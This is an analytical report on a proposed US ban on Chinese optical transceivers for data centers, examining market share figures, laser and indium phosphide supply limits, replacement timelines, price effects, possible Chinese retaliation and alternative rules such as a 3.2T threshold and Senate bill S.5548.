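Analysts doubt that other suppliers could fully replace new Chinese models for American buyers within two years, because most already have more orders than they can fill. But a ban on new models would remove only part of the Chinese supply at first. It would probably make data center construction slower and more expensive without stopping it.

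### What the market share figures measure

Estimates of the Chinese share of the transceiver market range from about half to two-thirds, mostly because research firms measure different things. Counterpoint Research counts units and revenue. TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) estimates contract manufacturing capacity, or how much factories could make for customers, though its title could easily be mistaken for a share of actual output. Cignal AI has estimated revenue and the share of capacity that a ban could affect.

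| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | nearly two-thirds | Chinese makers' share of units worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | about 60% | Chinese makers' share of world revenue from data center transceivers |
| TrendForce | about 56% | Chinese makers' share of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026 |
| TrendForce | about 46% | Share of capacity held by Chinese exporters that serve North America |
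| Cignal AI | roughly half | Share of world module capacity that a ban could affect |
| Counterpoint Research | about 27% | Innolight's share of revenue in 2025 |
| Cignal AI | 34% | Innolight's share of optical component revenue in the first quarter of 2026 |

With two-thirds of the units and 60% of the revenue, Counterpoint's first two figures, Chinese makers would get about three-quarters as much revenue per module as everyone else. Part of the gap may come from lower prices for the same product, and part from slower, cheaper modules, which Chinese cloud companies still buy because US export controls limit the AI chips they can get.

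The two Innolight figures are also compatible, since Cignal AI thinks the company's share rose by nine percentage points in the year to early 2026. The research firms disagree about who comes second. Counterpoint names Coherent, with 17%, while Cignal AI names Eoptolink. Martin Vallo, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, also puts Eoptolink ahead in *optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*. The order matters because Coherent is the largest candidate to replace Chinese supply, and a lower rank would mean it starts from a smaller base.

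TrendForce's 46% is probably the best guide to how much capacity a ban on Chinese companies would affect, because it leaves out Chinese makers that sell little to North America.

None of these figures gives the Chinese share of American purchases, which matters most for the cost of a ban. That share may be higher than the world average, because American cloud companies want the fastest modules, and Innolight and Eoptolink dominate that part of the market. Counterpoint estimates that the two companies supply roughly 60% of the 800G modules Nvidia sells under its own name, according to *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, a buyers' guide from the parts distributor Fusion Worldwide.

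Innolight's smaller American rivals sell far less than it does. Cignal AI estimates that US hyperscalers account for more than 60% of Innolight's business. At that share, Innolight's revenue from them in the first quarter of 2026 was at least $1.5 billion, about 19 times Applied Optoelectronics' revenue from all its data center customers.

### What limits new production

Most high-speed modules use one of two kinds of laser. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) generates light and encodes data in it on a single chip. A continuous-wave laser shines steadily while a separate silicon chip encodes the data.

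Lasers for transceivers were scarce well before the proposed ban was reported. The research firm LightCounting found that laser shortages held back transceiver shipments between 2023 and 2025, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. In 2025, demand for Lumentum's lasers exceeded what the company could make by about 30%, so it rationed them among key accounts, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). By then Nvidia had reserved so much capacity for electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs) that delivery times stretched beyond 2027, according to TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025).

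TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies had only 16% of the world's capacity to make these two kinds of laser in 2025, and expects their share to reach 28% by 2028. These figures suggest that most of the lasers that pass through China for assembly were made elsewhere.

Analysts disagree about whether components or module manufacturing would limit supply more. Vallo points to components, and thinks the main shortage is of factories that can turn indium phosphide into lasers good enough for a hyperscaler, rather than of the raw material. A working laser must still pass long-term reliability tests and burn-in, in which the manufacturer runs it under stress to find early failures. Vallo also expects pressure on signal-processing chips and on the connectors, lenses and fiber arrays that guide the light, which suppliers must now make to tighter tolerances. In April, TrendForce also named component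 shortages as the main limit on capacity, as reported in Compound Semiconductor's *AI optical transceiver market to reach $26b in 2026*. Cignal AI, however, thinks module manufacturing would be the hardest to expand.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Vallo is writing about the world's total output and Cignal AI about replacing the Chinese part of it. A ban would not reduce the number of lasers in the world. If Innolight built fewer modules for American customers, it would need fewer lasers from Lumentum, which could sell them to Innolight's competitors. But Innolight's assembly lines would not become available to those competitors in the same way. The ban would therefore leave the laser shortage roughly unchanged and add a shortage of factories that Chinese companies do not own.

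Transceiver factories are hard to build because a module's laser, lenses and fiber must line up almost perfectly, or too little light gets through. Manufacturers align these parts in cleanrooms with automated packaging machines, and Counterpoint says Coherent and Lumentum don't have enough of either to replace the Chinese volume.

They also lack what the industry calls yield at scale. Yield is the share of modules that pass their tests. A line that starts 100,000 modules a month ships 60,000 at a 60% yield and 90,000 at a 90% yield, with the same building and roughly the same staff. A new factory's yield usually starts low and improves as its engineers find the causes of failure. Counterpoint considers Innolight's ability to make difficult modules in huge numbers a bigger obstacle to rivals than its cheap labor. A new American plant would also have to train its workers.

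A module cannot go into a data center until the customer has qualified it, which means testing it with the customer's own equipment. Fusion Worldwide says this takes months. Because of optical component shortages, cloud companies are already moving from two or three qualified suppliers each to between five and seven, according to a LightCounting report summarized in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX*. This would soften the effect of a ban if the new suppliers were not Chinese. But the companies LightCounting mentions as having rising profits include two Chinese ones, Accelink and CIG.

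Every obvious replacement has a drawback. Coherent makes some of its products in China. Lumentum left the module business and returned only recently, by buying Cloud Light. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that Nvidia relies on heavily, told investors this year that widespread shortages had kept its shipments below demand. Cignal AI thinks Fabrinet would need years to replace Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine, the three Chinese makers that a ban would affect most.

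More capacity is coming in Southeast Asia, where American vendors have been outsourcing more of their manufacturing. I-Connect007's *AI Interconnect Boom Drives Southeast Asia Outsourcing Expansion* reports TrendForce's view that this gives newcomers a way into the market. The newcomers will face the same problems with yield and qualification as anyone else.

New designs are unlikely to make up for the loss of Chinese transceivers soon. Yole Group's 2025 outlook predicted that co-packaged optics would not materially affect sales of plug-in modules for three years, according to Vallo. Another design, linear pluggable optics, leaves out the module's signal processor and relies on the switch to clean up the signal. This saves power and avoids the need for a scarce chip, but manufacturers still have to assemble and test the modules.

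### How long replacement would take

Counterpoint wrote that Western makers could not replace Innolight and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. Fusion Worldwide restated this as saying they could do so after 12 to 24 months, which is much more optimistic, because Counterpoint gave only a minimum time and no date for full replacement.

Networking vendors told Fierce Network that a rushed American operation would take two to three years to set up, and that moving the whole supply chain might take five to ten. The longest estimate, a decade, came from companies speaking to White House officials, according to the November Reuters story on AsiaOne.

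The longer estimates probably cover more work than Counterpoint considered. The vendors in Fierce's report were talking about making everything in the United States, which a ban on Chinese companies alone would not require. Reuters' sources did not explain what the companies meant by complying, so the decade-long estimate could include replacing Chinese parts inside American modules.

All of these companies would benefit if officials believed that replacement would be slow. Their estimates may also not be independent, because Cisco, a networking vendor that attended the White House meeting, could be one of Fierce's unnamed sources. Counterpoint has less obvious reason to exaggerate, although it sells research to the industry and has not published the capacity calculation behind its estimate.

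Lumentum's Greensboro factory will need about three years to go from purchase to nearly full output, even though the building was already a chip plant. This roughly matches the vendors' estimate for a rushed project. Companies can expand existing operations faster. Applied Optoelectronics increased its monthly capacity by about two-thirds between August and November, and Coherent doubled its indium phosphide capacity in a year and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027, Ehsan reports.

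### A worked example

A simple calculation can test the claim that building would halt. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose American buyers purchase 100 transceivers a year, 60 from Chinese makers and 40 from everyone else. If a third of the Chinese transceivers are new models, a ban on new models would remove 20. Other makers would have to increase their sales to these buyers by 50%, from 40 to 60, to fill the gap. If the ban eventually covered every Chinese transceiver, they would have to increase sales by 150%, from 40 to 100.

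The one-third share is an assumption. The real share would start near zero, because the models on sale when the ban took effect would already have authorizations. Fusion Worldwide says transceivers refresh roughly every 18 months. If makers replaced their models at an even pace over that period, new models would make up a third of Chinese sales after six months and all of them after 18.

Cignal AI's forecast suggests quick turnover in modules. It expects many revisions of 1.6T modules and a cheaper round of 800G designs, and says all of these would certainly count as new. Chinese makers could delay the ban's effect by continuing to sell the older versions, but they would forgo the savings and improvements in the revised ones.

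Increasing output by 50% looks achievable given how fast companies in this industry have been growing. Coherent's data center revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was 79% higher than a year earlier according to Caixin's *Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长* (2026), or 85% higher according to Ehsan. Lumentum's systems division, which sells its finished transceivers, grew by 91% in the fiscal year to June, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum's quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*.

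But demand is growing too, and these companies have already promised much of their extra output to customers. Coherent's chief executive says 2027 is more or less booked out. TrendForce expected the market for AI transceivers to grow by about 57% in 2026, according to Compound Semiconductor. A fairer test would therefore also let demand rise over the year.

Suppose demand grows by 50%, from 100 to 150, and Chinese makers would have supplied 90 of that without a ban. If all the other makers grow by 79%, Coherent's lower figure, their supply would rise from 40 to about 72.

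| Share of Chinese modules barred | Chinese supply | Other makers | Total | Shortfall against demand of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 60 | 72 | 132 | 12% |
| All | 0 | 72 | 72 | 52% |

If the ban blocked a third of Chinese modules, American buyers would get 12% fewer modules than they wanted but 32% more than the year before. Data centers would keep opening, but more slowly than planned. This fits Gartner analyst Nader Henein's warning to Schuman about "placing a ceiling on capacity and growth".

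If every Chinese module were barred, supply would fall 28% below the previous year's. This would be a severe setback, forcing many companies to postpone projects, but far more would go ahead than the "virtually nothing" that Fierce's first vendor predicted. That prediction would be more plausible if the FCC required American-made modules and granted few exemptions, but even then, authorized models would normally stay on sale.

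The example is too optimistic in some respects. Coherent's growth figure measures revenue rather than the number of modules, and smaller makers may not grow as fast. The totals also combine different products, so buyers could have enough 800G modules and still lack the 1.6T modules that their newest switches need.

In other respects it is too pessimistic. Chinese makers could produce more of their authorized models to replace those they could no longer sell. American cloud companies could also install new Chinese modules in their overseas data centers, where FCC import rules don't apply, and save non-Chinese modules for US sites. They would probably gain less by outbidding foreign companies for non-Chinese modules, because few foreign buyers are comparable in size. Counterpoint says leading Chinese makers earn over 90% of their revenue from 800G and 1.6T modules abroad, mostly from US hyperscalers.

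### How far prices could rise

Jimmy Yu of Dell'Oro warned in Fierce Network of sharp price rises, and Counterpoint, TrendForce and Cignal AI also expect higher costs, but none of them has said how much higher. Their shared forecast is plausible because modules are already scarce without a ban. Demand for high-speed data center optics exceeds supply by roughly 30%, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, though the blog does not make clear whether this is LightCounting's estimate. Caixin reports that Coherent sees no obvious risk of oversupply even by 2028, but the company is making billions in sales from the boom, which gives it reason to be confident.

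The effect of a price rise would depend on transceivers' share of a data center's cost. No published figure for that share has surfaced, but company spending gives a rough idea. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, and Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion, according to Lightwave. Microsoft recently spent $45.2 billion in one quarter, or about $181 billion a year at that pace. Using the middle of Meta's range, the three companies' spending totals about $526 billion.

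Compound Semiconductor reports that TrendForce estimates the 2026 world market for AI transceivers at $26 billion, or 5% of that sum. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog gives $39 billion, or 7%, for a broader category of optical hardware. Many other companies also buy these products, so the three companies probably spend a smaller share on them. But some of their spending goes to things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses, so transceivers make up a larger share of their data center spending. A share of around 5% seems reasonable, with a wide margin of error.

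If transceivers are 5% of the cost of a data center, doubling their price would make it about 5% more expensive, and the 25% premium that one vendor expected for American-made gear would add a little over 1%. Hyperscalers have absorbed larger increases than either. Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 forecast because of memory prices, an amount equal to about half of the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's figure for the entire optics market.

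The small share also explains why prices could jump. A company would rather pay double for its modules than leave billions of dollars' worth of processors idle. If every large buyer would do the same, a shortage of even 12% can raise prices a lot before anyone buys fewer modules.

### Stockpiles and smaller buyers

Smaller buyers would probably lose out first. Geopolitical analyst Irina Tsukerman told Schuman that hyperscalers can negotiate directly with manufacturers and sign long contracts, while ordinary businesses and regional data center operators often depend on distributors of cheap Chinese modules. Aman Mahapatra of Tribeca Softtech said a company building its own AI cluster would be competing with Microsoft and Meta "for the same constrained supply and losing". Fierce's first vendor had the same worry about broadband and wireless companies.

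These are opinions, and the vendor sells to some of the companies concerned, but the laser shortage has already worked this way. Nvidia reserved capacity years ahead, and Lumentum prioritized its key customers. Many telecom networks would be partly protected because they use a different family of long-distance modules. Cignal AI expects a ban to have little effect on those modules, since non-Chinese companies such as Marvell, Ciena and Cisco's Acacia dominate that market and make them outside China.

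Mahapatra advised businesses to secure the transceivers they will need through 2028 before a ban appears, warning that panic buying would use up the non-Chinese supply. This is sensible for one company, but if every company did it, the early orders would bring forward the shortage they are meant to avoid.

In a buying guide, the distributor Fusion Worldwide recommends buying early for planned projects but advises against speculative stockpiling, because modules go out of date quickly and the government may drop the ban. Its advice to limit purchases is more credible because distributors profit from selling more, though Fusion also uses the guide to invite readers to browse its stock.

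There is less reason to hoard Chinese modules that already have authorizations, because sellers could normally keep importing them. Chinese makers would do better to get as many new models as possible authorized before the ban takes effect, which is usually quick with a supplier's declaration. If they did this for most of their 1.6T models, the first shortage could be much smaller than the product cycle suggests. The FCC could undo this by extending the ban to models authorized after a certain date, but no report says officials are considering that.

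### Delays from power and memory

A shortage of transceivers delays a data center only if everything else is ready. If transceivers arrive six months late, a site that got its power on time is held up for six months, but a site that has to wait nine months for electricity is not delayed any further.

The overall delay is hard to predict. Counterpoint warns that a blanket ban could set back new 800G and 1.6T clusters by several quarters, but it gave no estimate of how many clusters would otherwise have been ready. TrendForce says only that construction could slow. Cignal AI was more definite about a slowdown but left its market forecast unchanged in August because it did not believe the ban would happen.

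Shortages of power equipment would hold back both replacement suppliers and their customers, and have already held back Applied Optoelectronics' new production lines in Texas. A ban would increase demand for the transceivers made there but wouldn't speed up delivery of the equipment.

The recent memory shortage is the closest comparison. According to the first vendor cited by Fierce, Amazon kept building despite higher memory prices, while buyers with less money had trouble getting supplies. A mild transceiver shortage would probably have similar effects. The comparison fails if a data center needs a new module that only Chinese companies make in sufficient numbers, because paying more would not get around an import ban.

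## Narrower versions of the ban and the risk of Chinese retaliation

A ban on Chinese transceivers would send American buyers to companies that depend partly on China for indium phosphide, the material in their lasers. US firms have warned officials that Beijing might retaliate by banning exports of it, according to one of Reuters' sources. That risk is one reason to consider a milder rule. Officials are weighing a ban that would start only with 3.2T modules, and four senators have introduced a bill that covers sensitive federal systems. Officials could also give buyers more time to comply.

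### Why indium phosphide matters

Silicon emits light poorly, so manufacturers make the lasers for most high-speed modules from indium phosphide, which produces infrared light that travels well through glass fiber. They grow thin crystal layers on an indium phosphide wafer, form the lasers in those layers and cut the wafer into thousands of chips. The layers have to match the atomic spacing of the wafer, so a factory cannot easily switch to another material. Both EMLs and continuous-wave lasers need indium phosphide, so modules with silicon chips depend on it too.

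Three companies make most indium phosphide wafers: Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals in Japan, and AXT in Beijing. If China stopped exports, Lumentum's plant in North Carolina and Applied Optoelectronics' lines in Texas would have to compete for Japanese wafers. JX began expanding in 2025, but lasers are already scarce, so neither Japanese company is likely to have much to spare. China also refines most of the world's indium. South Korea, Japan and Canada refine smaller amounts.

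AI data centers need few laser wafers relative to their cost. An 800G module built with EMLs typically has eight, so a cluster with 600,000 of these modules needs 4.8 million lasers. Assuming, for illustration, that each wafer yields 5,000 good lasers, the cluster would need fewer than 1,000 wafers. American companies could easily store a year's supply if they could buy it, but losing a few thousand wafers could hold up data centers worth many billions of dollars.

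China already has a way to restrict this trade. In February 2025, on the day new US tariffs took effect, its commerce ministry began requiring export licenses for indium phosphide and two indium compounds used to grow the crystal layers, but not for indium metal. AXT sold less indium phosphide that spring while it waited for permits, and its sales recovered after it received some. Beijing could therefore cause a shortage by approving licenses slowly, without announcing a ban.

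China could also restrict supplies other than indium phosphide. Cignal AI says much of the industry's packaging, wafer material and passive components comes from China, even though most high-end lasers do not. It also thinks China's rare earth controls could cut off the supply of optical isolators, which stop reflected light from disturbing a laser and usually contain a crystal made with rare earths. A US company could then have enough lasers and still be unable to finish its modules.

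Cignal AI says the United States has "limited leverage" but also calls the situation "mutually assured destruction". These descriptions do not fit together well, because the second implies that China would suffer badly too. China probably would, since Innolight and its Chinese rivals depend on foreign lasers. If Beijing stopped all exports of indium phosphide, foreign laser makers would produce less and Innolight could run short of lasers.

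Beijing could limit the harm to its own companies by cutting off only American users. It took this approach in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and barred foreign buyers from passing them on to American users. Under a similar ban on indium phosphide, Mitsubishi Electric could keep making lasers for Chinese customers while Coherent and Lumentum looked for wafers elsewhere.

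### Beijing's warnings and the trade truce

The Chinese embassy in Washington made its strongest statement in the first Reuters report, on 4 August. According to Zhang (2026), *Reported US curbs on Chinese data center parts and solar tariffs*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the embassy said China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that caused "material harm to its interests". The embassy also urged Washington to listen to businesses in both countries.

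The embassy's November statements were a little milder. On 11 November it accused the United States of abusing state power and said China would safeguard its companies' rights. A week later it said China would "do what is necessary" to defend them, according to AsiaOne. Neither statement, as Reuters quoted it, repeated the phrase about material harm, and the embassy has not publicly mentioned indium phosphide.

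The wording is weak evidence of what Beijing plans, because Chinese officials use much the same language about other disputes. Zhang reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also promised in July to "do what is necessary" in response to the FCC's robot ban. The warning about indium phosphide comes from American companies that oppose the transceiver ban. China's past conduct makes it plausible, but there is no public evidence that Beijing has decided to retaliate this way.

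In 2025 Washington eased some trade restrictions under pressure from China. That October, China announced sweeping new rare earth controls. At the end of the month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in which China suspended those controls, initially for a year, and the United States suspended some of its own restrictions. China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Commerce Department then shelved several planned import restrictions, including one on Chinese data center equipment, as Cignal AI noted in August.

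Despite the truce, the FCC has barred new models of Chinese drones, routers, inverters and robots over the past year. Reuters calls the agency a "notable exception" to Trump's softer approach to China. In its November stories, Reuters did not mention any Chinese retaliation for those bans, which gives some support to officials who think Beijing would tolerate another one. A transceiver ban would be harder for Beijing to tolerate, however, because Innolight depends heavily on US hyperscalers and Chinese companies are counting on continued growth in AI.

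### Whether fear of retaliation should decide the matter

Supporters of a ban can answer that fear of retaliation, if it were decisive, would rule out any reduction in dependence, because every effective effort to replace Chinese transceivers would reduce Chinese companies' sales and give Beijing a reason to object. Waiting could also strengthen Beijing's threat. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to gain a larger share of laser capacity by 2028, and with more lasers of its own, China would lose less by cutting off foreign makers.

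This is a good argument against giving Beijing a permanent veto over American policy, but a less convincing one for acting now. The United States could first help Japanese or American companies produce more indium phosphide, then restrict Chinese modules once a cutoff would do less damage. Public funding for wafer factories would also give Beijing less to object to than a ban, since it wouldn't bar any Chinese company from selling its products. The networking vendors who want incentives instead of tariffs could support that approach.

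Delaying the ban helps only if the United States uses the time to reduce its dependence on China. If wafer production outside China grows faster than American demand, the United States will be in a stronger position in 2028 than it is today. Its position will be worse if cloud companies keep buying Innolight's modules and American laser makers keep relying on AXT's Beijing factory, and the same argument for delay will still apply.

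### A ban that starts at 3.2T

Morgan Stanley told clients in October 2026 that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese transceivers capable of 3.2 terabits per second. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that officials were considering this threshold, according to AsiaOne. The FCC has not discussed it publicly. Morgan Stanley expects production of these transceivers to ramp up in 2028 and widespread installation in 2029. Cignal AI expects production to begin in 2028.

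The FCC could write such a rule fairly easily, because its entry for robots already uses a weight threshold of 4.4 pounds. But under a speed limit, Chinese companies could keep introducing new 800G and 1.6T models, including the cheaper revisions that Cignal AI thinks a ban on all new models would block. They could also sell products just below the limit. Innolight, for example, has said it is working on Google's 2.4T Coherent Lite project, and a 2.4T module would still be legal.

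A data center operator could also use two Chinese 1.6T modules in place of one 3.2T module. This takes twice as many ports and usually more power, so it would be unattractive for the newest switches, but it would limit the harm from a shortage. Some co-packaged designs get their light from a separate plug-in laser unit. That unit carries no data, so a rule based on data speed would not cover it without a separate provision.

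The threshold would address the cloud industry's most urgent objection, that AI chips already bought could sit idle, because companies will connect nearly all of those chips with 800G or 1.6T modules. It would also give American makers two to three years to prepare, about as long as Fierce Network's vendors thought a rushed American operation would need. Reuters adds that the threshold could avoid antagonizing Beijing. That seems likely in the short term, since Chinese makers would lose no current sales, but Innolight would lose a large future market for which it is already developing products.

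The threshold does much less for security. If Chinese modules already contained a kill switch, the rule would let companies install many more of them before 2029. If the market grew steadily in line with Yole Group's forecast, buyers would spend about $134 billion on transceivers from 2026 to 2028. Chinese makers would receive about $80 billion of that if they kept a 60% share of revenue. Those are worldwide sums, but American companies are among the largest buyers.

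The threshold is better suited to reducing dependence over time. If American companies trusted the rule to last, they could plan 3.2T factories knowing that Chinese rivals would be shut out of the US market. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, just as Morgan Stanley expects wide installation to begin, so a new administration could drop the rule before most factories had recovered their costs.

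No company or trade group appears to have taken a public position on the 3.2T threshold. The House Select Committee on China urged the FCC to keep "new" China-linked transceivers out of American networks and made no exception for slower ones. Supporters of the ban who think the security risk is urgent would have good reason to think that a ban starting at 3.2T would come too late.

### The Senate bill on national security systems

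On 25 September 2026, the day after Xi attended a state dinner at the White House, four senators introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. The sponsors are Republicans John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). The bill, S.5548, went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

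Federal agencies could not buy transceivers made by Innolight, Eoptolink or their affiliates for national security systems. The Russian technology site SecurityLab reports in *Знаете, кто делает две трети оптики для мировых дата-центров?* (2026) that the restriction would also cover devices with firmware, software or components from these companies. TeraHop, Innolight's brand outside China, would presumably count as an affiliate. The commerce and defense secretaries could add more manufacturers.

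The ban would take effect after five years, and agencies could get temporary, renewable waivers if no suitable replacement existed. The Commerce Department would have to study available manufacturing capacity and plan an alternative supply chain. According to the sponsors' news release, in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026), the bill extends an existing restriction on buying Chinese chips for critical federal systems. Congress passed the chip restriction in December 2022 with the same five-year delay, so it takes effect in December 2027.

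Federal law defines a national security system mainly by its use in intelligence, code-making, military command or weapons. Commercial data centers would remain free to buy Chinese transceivers. Citi, another bank, described the affected purchases as a very small part of the transceiver market, according to *1700亿市值蒸发* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu. However, the definition includes systems that contractors run for an agency, so it could cover the classified clouds that Amazon and Microsoft operate for the government.

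The table compares how the three rules would treat four purchases of Innolight modules. It assumes that the FCC had authorized only the 800G model before its rule took effect, that Congress passed the Senate bill in 2027, and that no exemption applied.

| Purchase | Ban on new models | Ban from 3.2T | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised 1.6T module for a cloud company, 2027 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
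| 2.4T module for a cloud company, 2028 | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3.2T module for a cloud company, 2029 | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Older 800G module for a military intelligence system, 2033 | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

Unlike the FCC measures, the Senate bill (last row) restricts purchases instead of authorizations, so it would cover old models too. It would also protect the systems where sabotage could do the most harm in a war. But five years is a long time to leave a serious threat in place, and the bill would do little about a kill switch in the commercial data centers that run most American AI.

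Political support for the bill is partly tied to local industry. McCormick said the bill would give manufacturers in Pennsylvania a chance to expand, and Coherent has its headquarters there. Applied Optoelectronics is based in Texas, Cornyn's state. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette editorial *Bill limiting optical transceivers a sensible priority* (2026) backed the bill on national security grounds. According to Targeted News Service, the headline of Gallego's news release refers to preventing the use of Chinese transceivers "in the United States", but the subheading refers more accurately to sensitive federal networks.

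ITI wrote its letter of 13 August, which Reuters presented as the industry's objection, six weeks before the bill existed. In it, ITI asked the FCC not to list transceivers at all. No trade group appears to have publicly opposed S.5548 itself. ITI has called for targeted rules based on specific risks, so it would struggle to argue that this bill is too broad. Coherent and Lumentum did not respond to Reuters.

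Investors reacted much more strongly than the bill's terms justified. On 28 September, the first trading day after a Chinese holiday, Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC lost more than 170 billion yuan (well over $20 billion) in combined market value, according to a Huxiu column. The columnist attributes the losses to profit-taking after a long rise in the shares and fear of what might come next, and worries that Washington could later widen the definition of a national security system to include commercial clouds.

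The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. They could also try to attach it to an annual defense bill, which is how the chip restriction became law.

### How long a transition would need to be

A transition period would delay a ban without permanently exempting any generation of modules. FCC listings normally take effect on publication, but the agency has softened earlier bans with conditional approvals, which give particular companies a short transition. Netgear and Amazon have approvals until October 2027, but TP-Link, a router company with Chinese origins, applied in April and was still waiting, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. A general transition would help all buyers equally, including those whose suppliers had little chance of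 approval.

How long it would need to be depends on how much faster supply grows than demand. Suppose again that American buyers buy 100 transceivers a year, 40 of them from non-Chinese makers. If those makers increase their output by 79% a year, the lower estimate of Coherent's recent data center growth, they could eventually supply the whole market.

| Yearly growth in American demand | Time until other makers could meet all of it |
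|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 years |
| 40% | 3.7 years |
| 50% | 5.2 years |

These times are probably underestimates, because few companies can grow by 79% a year for long. In the last row, non-Chinese makers would have to increase output about twentyfold. Still, the calculation suggests that a one-year transition would be too short for a full ban and that the senators' five years is not absurdly long. The decade that cloud companies mentioned to White House officials would be reasonable only if supply barely outgrew demand or if the rule also covered Chinese parts inside American modules. Reuters does not report that the companies asked for a transition.

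A deadline also has to be believable. After the Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, it gave the company's existing customers a 90-day license and extended it repeatedly until August 2020. If cloud companies expected similar extensions for transceivers, they would have little reason to sign long contracts with more expensive suppliers, and those suppliers would be slow to expand production. The FCC could reduce this problem by barring a growing share of models each year, so buyers would have to start switching before the final date.

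Beijing could restrict indium phosphide exports well before the deadline, as soon as Washington announced the ban. American laser makers would then need more wafers than ever for their new factories. A transition would therefore protect buyers from a sudden shortage of modules but could leave the replacement suppliers exposed to Chinese restrictions for years. Long-term wafer contracts in Japan or new wafer production in the United States could reduce that risk only if they came early in the transition.
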